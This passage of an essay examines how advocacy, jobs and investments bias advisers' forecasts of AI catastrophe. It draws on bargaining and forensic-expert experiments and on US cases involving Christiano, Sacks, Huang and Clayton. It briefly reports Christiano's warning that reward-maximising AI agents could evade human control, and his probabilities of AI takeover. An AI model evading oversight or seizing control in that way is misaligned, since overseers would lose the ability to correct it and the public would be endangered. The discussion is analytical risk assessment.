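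Recording forecasts as numbers makes it possible to score them and helps readers understand them. In 1961 American military planners put the chance that an invasion of Cuba would succeed at about 30%. *Value of Precision* (2017) recounts that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, in their written report to President Kennedy, said only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The report's author thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable odds.

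People who forecast AI catastrophe usually give a number, which the Joint Chiefs did not. Training in forecasting is cheap and available to anyone, and some of these forecasters have also had their forecasts reviewed, in the tournaments and the adversarial collaboration. But they have no repeated questions with known outcomes, and many of the most prominent have a company, a cause or a reputation that benefits from a particular answer.

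Short factual quizzes, like the seed questions in Cooke's classical model, might reveal which advisers are overconfident in general, since the officials Friedman studied were overconfident about both present facts and future events. Correcting such an adviser's estimate of catastrophe is harder than detecting the overconfidence.

Mandel and Barnes corrected their analysts' underconfidence with a formula that pushes each probability $f$ further from 50%:

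$$t = \frac{f^{\,2.2}}{f^{\,2.2} + (1-f)^{2.2}}$$

Adjusting the Canadian analysts' forecasts with a formula reduced their typical calibration error from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. The researchers advise other organisations to study their own forecasts before using the formula, which would have made the forecasts of the officials Friedman surveyed less accurate. If an AI expert who says 10% is like the analysts, the formula changes that figure to 0.8%. If the expert is like the officials, whose 10% statements were true 32% of the time, the figure should be 32%.

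## How taking a side affects forecasts and advice

Finance ministries tend to forecast the growth that suits them, but their errors don't show whether officials knowingly change the figures or come to believe them. The same uncertainty applies to anyone who campaigns about AI, for restraint or for speed, and then advises a government. Different incentives might lead an adviser who knowingly distorts a forecast to give their real estimate, but an adviser whose judgement has shifted already believes the forecast they give.

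### A model of shading

Under the extended Brier formula, an adviser who believes the probability of catastrophe is $p$, and who gains influence worth $kr$ from reporting $r$, does best by reporting $r = p + k/2$. A negative $k$ means the adviser gains by reporting a lower probability. The formula is only an illustration, since nobody has measured its quantities for a real adviser.

But the accuracy penalty, $(r-p)^2$, matters only if somebody eventually scores the forecast. If the chance of that is $s$, the adviser maximises $kr - s(r-p)^2$, and the best report becomes

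$$r = p+\frac{k}{2s}$$

Even a weak incentive then has a large effect on questions that will probably never resolve. Here is what an adviser who believes 10% would report:

| Chance that anyone scores the forecast | Report if $k = 0.02$ | Report if $k = -0.02$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11% | 9% |
| 10% | 20% | 0% |
| 2% | 60% | 0% |
| 1% | 100% | 0% |

If the question never resolves, nothing in the model restrains the report. Any positive $k$ leads to 100% and any negative $k$ to zero.

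Averaging the forecasts of one adviser from each side cancels out the shading only when the shading is small. In this example, both advisers believe the risk is 10%. If there is a 10% chance that their forecasts will be scored, they report 20% and 0%, which average to 10%. If the chance is 2%, they report 60% and 0%, which average to 30%, because the alarmed adviser can exaggerate by up to 90 percentage points while the reassuring one can understate by only ten.

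Honesty and concern for reputation presumably keep most advisers from such extremes. Earlier models had assumed either that people can withhold information but not lie, or that they can lie without consequence. The economist Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* studies the cases in between. Kartik shows that people can convey more information when lying has some downside for them.

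### What a listener can still learn

A minister who knows an adviser's incentives can't reliably subtract the exaggeration, because the adviser would expect this and exaggerate more, and the minister would expect that too. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models such exchanges when statements carry no direct penalty and nobody can check them. The informed person can credibly report only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and the ranges become fewer and wider as the two people's interests diverge.

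Suppose an adviser knows the true risk, but a minister knows only that it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. The minister wants the policy's strength to match the risk, and the adviser wants it to match a risk higher by $d$. Each one's loss is the square of the gap between the actual policy and the one he or she wanted. If $d = 0.1$, the minister can't trust an exact figure, because an adviser who knew the risk was 20% would say 30% if the minister would believe it.

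The adviser can still credibly send one of two vague messages, "below 30%" or "above 30%". The minister responds with a policy suited to the middle of the range, which is 15% or 65%. An adviser who knows that the risk is exactly 30% wants a policy suited to 40%, halfway between those two, and so has no preference between them. The adviser prefers the 15% policy at any lower risk and the 65% policy at any higher risk, and so has no reason to lie.

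In general, each range must be wider than the one below it by $4d$, and $N$ ranges fit between 0% and 100% only if

$$2N(N-1)\,d < 1$$

| Adviser's bias $d$ | Most messages possible | Ranges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7 | From 0–2% up to 74–100% |
| 5 points | 3 | 0–13%, 13–47%, 47–100% |
| 10 points | 2 | 0–30%, 30–100% |
| 25 points or more | 1 | 0–100% |

The adviser can credibly tell the minister which of two ranges the risk falls in only if the bias $d$ is less than a quarter. At a quarter or more, no message is informative, and the minister does best to ignore the adviser. The threshold is a quarter of the range of uncertainty, so if everybody already agreed that the risk was between 0% and 20%, a bias of five percentage points would be enough for this to happen.

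The ranges are narrow at the bottom because the adviser in this example leans towards alarm. A low figure from such a person is therefore quite informative, while a high one is little help in judging how high the risk is. The opposite is true of an adviser who leans towards calm, whose warnings deserve more attention than their reassurances.

Bias also hurts the adviser. In the example with two messages, the adviser's expected loss is about 0.041. An adviser known to be incapable of lying would lose only $d^2 = 0.01$, because the minister would match the policy to the true risk. A reputation for honesty would therefore benefit even an adviser who cared only about the policy.

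The model assumes a single adviser who knows the truth and a minister who knows how biased the adviser is. A minister who doesn't recognise the bias may believe an exaggerated number, which gives the adviser more reason to exaggerate.

### Mock litigants

In both models, the adviser's belief is fixed. To find out whether taking a side can change what people believe, researchers have to assign them to sides at random and give them a reason to be accurate.

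*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports an experiment in which 98 business students negotiated over a lawsuit about a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Each student played either the plaintiff, who wanted $100,000, or the defendant. Both sides read the same 27 pages of evidence, and each knew the other had read them. Before negotiating, the students guessed what a judge had awarded after reading the same material, and they earned money or course marks for a close guess. The judge had awarded $30,560.

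In the 26 pairs that received no further instructions, the plaintiff's guess was on average $21,783 higher than the defendant's, a gap of more than two thirds of the actual award. In the researchers' earlier experiments, plaintiffs predicted almost twice as much as defendants. Participants earned the most by guessing honestly, so the gap looks like a difference in belief rather than a negotiating tactic.

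It was also expensive, because each side paid $5,000 in imaginary legal fees for every five minutes without a settlement. Across the whole experiment, the average starting gap was $6,562 for pairs that settled and $41,800 for pairs that did not.

The researchers asked the other 23 pairs to list the weaknesses of their own case before guessing. The average gap between their guesses was $4,676, and 4% of them failed to settle, compared with 35% of the pairs who weren't asked to do this. The estimate of the gap is rough, and a true gap of $15,000 would be compatible with it. The instructions may also have suggested the answer, because they told plaintiffs that judges often award less than plaintiffs expect, and told defendants the reverse. Students could have adjusted their guesses to match without thinking harder about the case.

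Warning people about the bias was not enough to reduce it. In earlier work by the same researchers, students who learned about the bias expected it in their opponents but seemed to think they were immune. Friedman's experiment with security officials was more encouraging, since two minutes of reading about overconfidence slightly improved their scores.

The bias seems to arise while people read. The same three researchers and Colin Camerer reported in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) that negotiations broke down more often when people knew their role while studying the file. Hippel and Hoeppner repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (2019), with largely similar results. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), Babcock and Loewenstein conclude that people evaluate information selectively, and describe a similar bias among teachers' unions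 and school boards negotiating in Pennsylvania. If the bias does arise during reading, it matters whether an AI campaigner studied the evidence before or after joining the campaign.

### Forensic experts with a client

Students playing a role for half an hour may not behave like professionals with a duty to be impartial. Daniel Murrie, a psychologist who trains forensic evaluators, used to think that duty was enough to prevent bias. According to UVA Health's *Bias in the courtroom*, he would once have said, "We really are unbiased, because we're required to be."

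*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013) reports an experiment in which Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two standard tests of how dangerous an offender is. Three weeks later, 108 of them returned and were paid $100 a file to score offenders for what they thought was a large legal case. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, a retired lawyer talked to them for 15 minutes, telling half that he represented the prosecution and the other half the defence. All of them then scored the same offenders, and only four guessed that it was an experiment.

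On the more subjective test, a checklist of psychopathic traits, prosecution experts scored the three main offenders about three points higher on average than defence experts did. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs. Ordinary disagreement should have produced such a gap in under 3%. The largest effect in the study was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of this size means the prosecution expert would give the higher score in about 73% of pairs, compared with 50% if the side made no difference.

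The client's side mattered a lot, but individual differences mattered too. In at least a quarter of the pairs, the defence expert would have scored the offender at least as high as the prosecution expert. Because the experiment had no neutral group, it can't show whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's too low, or both. It also can't show whether the bias was sincere, because some experts may have hoped that a satisfied client would hire them again.

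Some evidence, however, suggests that the experts were sincere. When the researchers later sent them their scores and asked who was most vulnerable to this bias, public-service experts named private practitioners, older experts named younger ones, and newcomers named experienced ones. Experience, speciality and attitude to sex offenders did not predict the differences in scores.

The effect was smaller on the other test. Palo Alto University's *What should forensic psychologists know about PCL-R training for field reliability challenges* explains that this test is more structured and requires less judgement. There is no scoring manual for estimating the probability of AI catastrophe, so taking a side has even more room to influence the answer.

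Later experiments have had mixed results. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) asked 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany to judge whether an allegation of child sexual abuse was credible. Participants learned from a letter and a phone summary that they were working for either the defence, the alleged victim's lawyers or the court. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average rating was about 20 for the defence, 27 for the victim's side and 28 for the court. The differences narrowly missed statistical significance ($p = 0.06$).

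Participants' choice of evidence did differ by side. Those working for the defence put more weight on evidence against the allegation than those working for the victim's lawyers. The difference was 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1 and only just significant ($p = 0.047$). The letters also argued each client's case, so some of the difference may come from what participants had read rather than from loyalty.

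Half of the participants used a structured method developed for intelligence analysts, listing the evidence and marking whether each item fitted each of three explanations, but this made no significant difference. Otzipka and Volbert also describe two earlier sets of experiments that used the same materials as each other. Only one produced the bias, and asking people to consider alternative explanations did little or nothing in either. Perhaps listing the weaknesses of one's own case works better than considering alternatives in general, but the hint in Babcock and colleagues' instructions could explain their success just as well. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI, people spent weeks on the other side's arguments and hardly changed their forecasts.

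The experiments are good evidence that being assigned an arbitrary side can change what people sincerely believe, though not that it always does. But the effects are small compared with the gap between forecasts of AI catastrophe. Plaintiffs predicted damages almost twice as high as defendants did, whereas the concerned group's median forecast of AI catastrophe ended more than 150 times higher than the sceptics'. A factor of two in a damages award isn't directly comparable to a factor of two in a probability, and years of campaigning may change beliefs far more than a 15-minute talk. Still, taking sides seems unlikely to explain most of a gap that large.

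### What advocacy does to credibility

Advocates would gain less influence by shading their claims if listeners discounted what they said. Many scientists expect listeners to do this, and avoid advocacy for fear of losing the public's trust. *Controversy matters*, a study of how the public sees scientists who advocate, notes that people on both sides of this argument have relied more on assumption and anecdote than on evidence. Scholars also disagree about what counts as advocacy. Some think a scientist is either advocating or not, while the climate scientist Simon Donner describes a continuum that depends on how much a message relies on value judgements.

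In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran one of the first experiments on how advocacy affects a scientist's credibility. The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* says they showed more than 1,200 American adults the biography of an invented climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of six versions of a Facebook post by him, with different degrees of advocacy. According to ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists than previously*, five of the six did no harm to his credibility or his colleagues'. The exception was a call to build more nuclear power stations.

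About 200 people read each post, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest loss of credibility. Reactions to one post by a stranger are also weak evidence of what happens to a scientist who campaigns for years. Donner welcomed the study in a commentary, but *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) quotes his warning that it should "not be mistaken as a green light" for scientists to say anything they like.

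Two experiments in *Values in environmental research* suggest that scientists who publicly acknowledge their values may lose credibility. The effect seemed to depend on whether the listener shared those values, whether the scientist's conclusion matched them, and whether the scientist was describing the research or recommending a policy. A scientist who says "I campaign for a pause, and here is my estimate" could therefore lose trust that a less candid colleague keeps.

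*Advocacy*, a 2025 study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, distinguishes credibility with the public from credibility with other scientists. Losing either could worry a scientist, but it is other scientists who can judge whether the research is sound, which surveys of the public can't measure. *Narratives of hope and concern?* points out that there is also little research on scientists who share personal views and feelings, and a catastrophe probability is mostly a personal view.

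All these studies measured whether people trusted a scientist, not whether the scientist deserved that trust. If Kotcher's result applies to AI, the public would discount an advocate's estimate little or not at all, even though it may need discounting. That would help honest advocates but be bad for governments. Officials may be more suspicious than Facebook users, but these experiments did not test officials.

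### Whether belief or advocacy came first

None of this proves that campaigners' estimates are inflated, since a high estimate may have led them to campaign. Someone who concludes that the danger is negligible and the benefits enormous has just as good a reason to campaign against restrictions. If we treated advocacy as proof of bias, we would trust only experts who don't act on their beliefs.

Courts have the same problem with expert witnesses. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists* (2013) suggests that a partisan expert may say what they are paid to say, may unconsciously favor the side that hired them, or may sincerely hold unusual views that a lawyer sought out. A minister who wants support for an AI policy can also seek out a sincere expert who lends it support, because honest experts' estimates of the probability of catastrophe cover almost the whole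 range.

Experts also choose their clients. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 American forensic psychologists who worked in places with the death penalty. She measured their support for it on a scale from 1 to 9 and asked whose requests they would accept in capital cases.

| Would accept work from | Number | Average support for the death penalty |
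|---|---|---|
| Defence, or defence and court, but not prosecution | 18 | 2.0 |
| Court only | 6 | 3.2 |
| All three | 140 | 3.3 |
| None | 42 | 2.7 |
| Prosecution, or prosecution and court, but not defence | 0 | – |

Some experts clearly held their beliefs before they took a side, but the experts available to each side differed only slightly. The average attitude score was about 3.2 among the 158 psychologists willing to work for the defence and 3.3 among the 140 willing to work for the prosecution. That gap is roughly an eighth of a standard deviation, much less than the largest effect that Murrie and colleagues produced by telling experts who their client was. The comparison is loose, because one study measured attitudes and the other measured scores given to offenders. It also leaves out lawyers' ability to pick the most sympathetic expert available.

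For AI advocates, both explanations can produce the same results in a one-time survey, however large the sample. Suppose 20 campaigners for restraint give an average catastrophe probability of 30%, and 80 other researchers give 5%. The campaigners may have already believed 30% and joined because of it. Or they may have believed 5%, joined because of a friend or a job offer, and changed their minds among people who were more worried.

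The campaigners' earlier statements could distinguish the two. If their average was 20% before they joined, then 15 of the 25 percentage points between the groups existed beforehand, and at most ten can be due to campaigning. Even those ten may have another cause, since new AI systems could have alarmed everybody. The right comparison is with researchers who had also said 20% and never joined. If their average has since risen to 24%, then

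$$\text{effect of joining} \approx (30-20)-(24-20) = 6 \text{ percentage points}$$

The same calculation applies to someone who joins an AI company or a campaign for faster development, but the signs are reversed if the new role makes the person less worried.

The estimate can still mislead if people join a campaign when their worry is already growing. Their forecasts would have kept rising anyway, but the estimate would wrongly include that rise in the campaign's effect. Several earlier forecasts from each person would show whether the rise began before they joined.

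Such a record needs dated probabilities for the same outcome and deadline, given before the person took the role, the salary or the public commitment. A first estimate in a resignation post or an open letter comes too late. Old essays and interviews may show whether someone was worried, but a phrase like "serious risk" could mean 2% or 40%. Forecasts made for a tournament or a research panel are better. The Forecasting Research Institute already has such forecasts from its 2022 tournament and from LEAP, its long-running expert panel, and could follow participants who later enter government or start to campaign.

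Public statements alone, however complete the record, cannot show whether a person's belief changed or only what they chose to report. Researchers would also need a confidential forecast from about the same time as a public one. If an adviser gives a confidential panel a probability of 10% and a parliamentary committee 30%, for the same outcome, deadline and conditions, the adviser is probably adjusting the public forecast. If the adviser tells both 30% after years of telling both 10%, the adviser's belief has probably changed, and researchers could then judge how much the role contributed by comparing the adviser with people who never took a side.

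## Risk advocates, investors and vendors as advisers in the United States

In April 2024 Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, chose Paul Christiano, one of the best-known forecasters of AI catastrophe, as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, where he would test AI systems. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement. In January 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist with stakes in hundreds of technology companies, began advising President Trump on AI. Critics said that Christiano's beliefs and Sacks's investments would bias their work.

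### The numbers behind "50% doom"

Headlines gave Christiano's estimate as a 50% chance of doom. His own 2023 post on the subject gave several probabilities for different outcomes, which *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* sets out:

| Outcome | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% |
| Most humans die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| Most humans die for other reasons linked to AI, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
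| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI | 46% |

The figure closest to the headlines is the 46%, which is a sum:

$$\underbrace{22\%}_{\text{takeover}} + \underbrace{9\%}_{\text{mass death without takeover}} + \underbrace{15\%}_{\text{other ways of messing up}} = 46\%$$

The last 15 percentage points include people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments. Outcomes in which most humans die account for only 20 of the 46 percentage points, and more than half of the total involves no AI takeover.

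In a discussion of the post, Christiano did give a figure of about 50%, but for the chance of takeover by AI systems that humans build if nobody tried to prevent it. He put that chance at 15% given the efforts he expected. He had also said on a podcast that there was a 10% to 20% chance of a takeover with many or most humans dead. Al-Sibai quotes that range in *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, but the headline gives only the upper figure.

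He advised readers not to defer to any of the numbers in the post, and warned that he might say 33%, 50% or 66% on different days. A reader who saw only "50% doom" would not have known which outcome "doom" referred to or how uncertain he was about the estimate.

### The objections to his appointment

Shortly before the appointment became official, a press report claimed that NIST employees were in revolt over it and that some had threatened to resign. They reportedly feared for the institute's objectivity because of Christiano's links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future.

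The report relied on at least two anonymous sources. It did not identify them as NIST employees or give the number of people who had threatened to leave, so the revolt could have involved two colleagues or a large part of the staff. The worry was reasonable either way, because a person who already expects AI systems to seek power might read an ambiguous test result as evidence that they do, or spend the institute's time on AI takeover and neglect more ordinary harms.

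Christiano's defenders could point to his technical record. The U.S. Department of Commerce, in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, cites his doctorate in computer science and his leadership of a team at OpenAI. There he pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI systems on people's judgements of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and started the testing project that became METR. The forecasters in the 2023 adversarial collaboration considered METR's findings the most likely to narrow their disagreement.

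His record was in machine learning, but the job covered abilities "of national security concern". If those included help with biological or chemical weapons, he would have needed colleagues who knew those subjects.

The department said that Christiano would design and run tests of the most advanced models, and give guidance on testing and reducing risks. The job description did not include setting policy or deciding which models companies could release. People who distrust a test result can repeat the test, but they can't check a catastrophe probability that way. The forensic experts in the earlier experiment were also less partisan on the more structured of their two tests. Still, the person who runs the tests helps choose which dangers to look for and what result counts as alarming, and officials may base policy on the findings.

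### Christiano joins OpenAI's board

In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business. He also joined the committee that oversees safety and security across the company, and became a non-voting observer on the company's board.

News reports differed on whether he still worked for the government. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) described him as a former official, and Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* said he "served as" a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the AI Safety Institute. Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* said he "is" a government adviser.

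Christiano almost certainly kept his government role when he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. The best evidence is the foundation's announcement, which describes the role in the present tense and adds in a footnote that, as a senior technical adviser, he will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. He would have no reason to promise that if he had left the government.

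The recusal is rightly broad, because a bad result for a rival's model could help OpenAI as much as a good result for its own. But testing models was the main part of the job Raimondo gave him in 2024, and he can no longer do it for the government. It is less clear whether he must also stay out of discussions about standards that would apply to every developer, including OpenAI.

Financial News reported criticism that AI companies hire senior officials to influence regulation. In 2024, critics had nearly the opposite worry, that Christiano would be too hard on AI companies. A seat on OpenAI's board might make him more lenient towards that company. In his first public statement, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) showed no sign of this, writing that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. But one statement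 at the start of a job is weak evidence of how he will judge the company after several years on its board.

### "Meaningful risk"

Christiano warned in the same statement of a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He gave two main reasons. The first was that AI systems might be able to do all AI research within several months to several years, and six months of such research could bring more algorithmic progress than the past decade. The second was that companies train AI agents to obtain as much reward as possible, which could lead the agents to evade human control. He thought recent incidents had shown that this risk was not just theoretical.

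A footnote puts the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Christiano adds that the numbers express his beliefs and do not come from a model. Taken together, they imply that the risk in the second and third years, if the first passes safely, is

$$\frac{15\% - 4\%}{100\% - 4\%} \approx 11.5\%$$

or about 6% a year. He therefore expects the yearly risk to rise.

In 2023 he put the risk of AI takeover at 22%, with no calendar date, although "loss of control" and "takeover" may not mean exactly the same thing. If 22% is still his overall estimate, about two thirds of the risk falls before September 2029, and the risk after that is only about 8% if control has not been lost by then. Otherwise his overall estimate has risen. It is unclear from his statement which is true, but he clearly thinks the danger is close, which readers could not have known from his 2023 numbers.

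Christiano comes closer than most advisers to having the dated record that researchers would need to measure how a role affects judgement. He published one set of estimates before he entered government and another when he joined a company's board. But the two sets cover different outcomes and periods, and AI systems improved enormously in between, so researchers can't tell from them whether either job changed his judgement.

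Nobody can score the 2023 estimates yet. Their ten-year period starts only when somebody builds AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and there is no agreed test for whether humanity has irreversibly messed up its future. The 2026 estimates have deadlines, but a few years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence. Reaching September 2029 safely would favour an estimate of 0.1% over Christiano's 15% by only about 1.18 to 1.

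The phrase "meaningful risk" can't be scored for accuracy without the footnote, and Raj, reporting on the warning, quoted the phrase but left out the numbers. In 2023 the press had repeated a number without saying which outcome it referred to.

### David Sacks and his investments

Trump chose Sacks as his "AI and crypto czar" in December 2024. Sacks was a former PayPal executive and a co-founder of the investment firm Craft Ventures. According to the New York Times investigation *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends* (2025), he drafted part of the administration's AI Action Plan. *AI.gov Inadvertent Disclosure Reveals President’s Plan* (2025), by the law firm Mintz, describes his first public remarks on AI in office as deregulatory and pro-industry.

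Sacks has openly dismissed catastrophic forecasts. In August 2025 he wrote on X that "doomer narratives" had wrongly predicted that one AI model would rapidly improve itself into a superintelligence and leave its competitors behind. He had a point about the competitors, at least, since even the *AI 2027* team later estimated that the leading American company was no more than two months ahead. But he was criticising a prediction about speed, and a slow or crowded race could still end in a loss of control. His post gave no probability of catastrophe, so it can't be compared with Christiano's numbers.

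Sacks's advice has matched his stated views. He helped shape a December 2025 executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considered onerous. Six months later, he welcomed the shortening of a voluntary government review of advanced models from 90 days to 30. He explained in a post, summarised by MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026), that companies could now take part without delaying their releases.

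Both policies were likely to help AI companies, and Sacks had stakes in many of them. Axios (2025), citing a White House memo, reported that he was giving up his interests in companies such as xAI and Meta, and that he and Craft Ventures had already sold about $200 million of crypto-related assets. But the NPR report *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (Michigan Public, 2025) found that he and the firm still had more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI. *New report examines how David Sacks might profit from Trump administration role* reports that the Times counted 449 AI companies among 708 technology investments.

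A count like this can mislead, because it gives tiny and huge stakes equal weight and because many ordinary software companies now call themselves AI companies. The value of the stakes matters more, but his public filings did not give the value of those he still held.

### What the waivers allowed

A federal criminal law bars officials from working on particular government matters that affect their own financial interests. The government can waive the rule if an interest is "not so substantial" that it would probably affect the integrity of the official's work. Sacks received one waiver for crypto and another for AI.

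Senator Elizabeth Warren quotes the crypto waiver in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). The White House acknowledged that Sacks could affect the value of his own investments, but reasoned that they were a small part of his wealth. His private stakes in crypto companies came to less than 3.8% of his investment assets.

Using a percentage makes the test easier for rich people to pass. For someone with $1 billion invested, 3.8% is $38 million, and a policy that raised the value of that holding by a fifth would be worth $7.6 million to them. Most people would call that a substantial sum. The argument for using a percentage is that $7.6 million may well matter less to a billionaire than $50,000 does to a civil servant.

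Kathleen Clark, an expert on government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that these were "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a presidential pardon issued in advance. Sacks answered that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments and that the job had cost him money. He denied the Times's conclusion that he had positioned himself to benefit, and several technology leaders supported him (Fortune, 2025).

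Both claims can be true, since Sacks may have lost money on the investments he sold and still stand to gain from those he kept. The sales are evidence in his favour, because someone who wanted only to profit from the post would have tried to keep everything.

He also said that the Office of Government Ethics, the federal agency that oversees these rules, had approved his waivers. According to Warren's letter, however, the crypto waiver recorded that the White House had consulted the office, as the law requires, but left the decision to the White House. Warren wrote that it was unclear whether the office had supported or opposed the waiver.

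### A part-time official

Sacks was a special government employee, a category meant for temporary work. These employees may work for the government for up to 130 days in any 365 and may keep a private salary. Sacks remained a partner at Craft Ventures. Warren argued that the public could not check the information about his wealth in the waivers because his financial disclosure form was confidential.

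In September 2025 Warren and seven other members of Congress asked him how many days he had worked. They calculated that he would have reached day 130 on 25 July if he had worked every business day since the inauguration (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). Craft Ventures said he was dividing his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit. Any day on which an official does more than trivial work counts, wherever the official does it, so dividing his weeks this way would not by itself have kept him under the limit.

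Sacks has since left the post, but by June 2026 he was co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), from the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog plainly hostile to him, lists the AI coding company Replit and the defence contractor Anduril among Craft Ventures' investments.

Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, told NPR that Sacks's judgment was a "bigger problem" than his conflicts of interest. Bannon is also an advocate, since he wants a pause on work towards superintelligence. But he is right to separate the two complaints, because Sacks's view of catastrophic risk would be no more or less accurate if he sold all his shares.

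### Jensen Huang, the vendor

Jensen Huang of Nvidia also advises Trump on AI, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). His financial interest is larger and simpler than Sacks's, because a long pause in AI development would reduce Nvidia's chip sales.

The conflict-of-interest law applies to government employees, including temporary ones. Someone who advises a president informally, without an appointment, needs no waiver, files no disclosure form and can advise for any number of days. A form would reveal little about Huang, because his business is already well known. People can judge his public objection that no science supports Hinton's 10% to 20% estimate without having to trust him, but they can't judge what he tells the president in private.

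### Jay Clayton's task force

On 4 October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after the president's preferred term for AI. Financial Express's *Who is Jay Clayton?* describes a career in corporate law, financial regulation and federal prosecution. He has no background in technology and no obvious financial interest in AI comparable to Sacks's or Huang's.

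Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. According to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, its vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office; and Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission. Vice President JD Vance and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, are members, and Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice will take part from outside. None of them is an AI safety researcher, but the force also plans to consult public interest groups, religious organisations and AI companies.

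The force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that the force would leave managing the risks mainly to industry. The newspaper also reported that the force's charter asks for ways to strengthen the federal response under existing legal powers. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Clayton rejected a pause on CNBC four days before his appointment. He argued that the government could promote AI and safety together, as it had with aviation. Clayton is open to the complaint that he reached his conclusion before the review, just as someone who had called for a pause shortly before leading it would be.

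He told the Wall Street Journal that "The risk of not being first is high." As a forecast, this is as vague as "meaningful risk" without its footnote, since he did not say how high, by when or what would happen. It also covers only part of the decision. Suppose that moving faster lowers the chance of coming second by $a$ but raises the chance of catastrophe by $c$. If $L$ is the loss from coming second and $K$ is the loss from a catastrophe, speed is worthwhile only if

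$$aL > cK$$

If $a$ is 20 percentage points and $c$ is one, speed is the better choice only if a catastrophe would be less than 20 times as bad as coming second. Clayton's statement is about $a$ and $L$, whereas Christiano warns about the catastrophe and says much less about the loss from coming second. Clayton also argues that being first would make the country better able to deal with the dangers, which would mean that $c$ could be negative. That might be true, but it is a claim about AI safety, and his intelligence post and legal career give him no special knowledge of that subject.

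### Money, employment and conviction

These four cases show how a conflict between commitment and advice arises, and which kinds of commitment the law covers. They don't show how often the conflict distorts the advice. Reporters and critics wrote about these men because they were prominent or controversial, much of what they tell officials is private, and nobody knows what they would have said without the belief, the job or the shares.

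| Source of bias | Example | What the conflict-of-interest law does |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Sacks's stakes in AI companies | Bars the official from matters affecting them, unless the government grants a waiver |
| Employment | Christiano's seat on the OpenAI Foundation's board | Treats the organisation's financial interests as the official's own |
| Conviction | Christiano's fear of a takeover, or Sacks's contempt for "doomer narratives" | Nothing |

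Money is the easiest to deal with, because an official can sell shares and outsiders can check that the sale took place. An investor would lose everything in an extinction along with everyone else, so owning AI companies may seem to give a person every reason to be careful. But the gains come to the investor and the risk falls on everybody. If dropping a safety rule would earn an adviser $10 million and raise the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, a purely selfish adviser would favour dropping it unless he valued his own survival at more than

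$$\frac{\$10\text{ million}}{0.001} = \$10\text{ billion}$$

Warren and Representative Melanie Stansbury have proposed stricter rules for temporary officials. A press release from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) says their bill would have made Sacks's disclosure form public, required the ethics office's agreement for his waivers, and forced him to withdraw from more decisions affecting his investments.

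Employment is a harder case, because a job involves colleagues, loyalty and a future career as well as pay. The law's rules on board members would explain Christiano's recusal. The law does not count loyalty to the president as a conflict, since carrying out the president's policy is part of an official's job. But Clayton works for a president who insisted that the force keep America ahead, so a report recommending a slowdown would go against his instructions.

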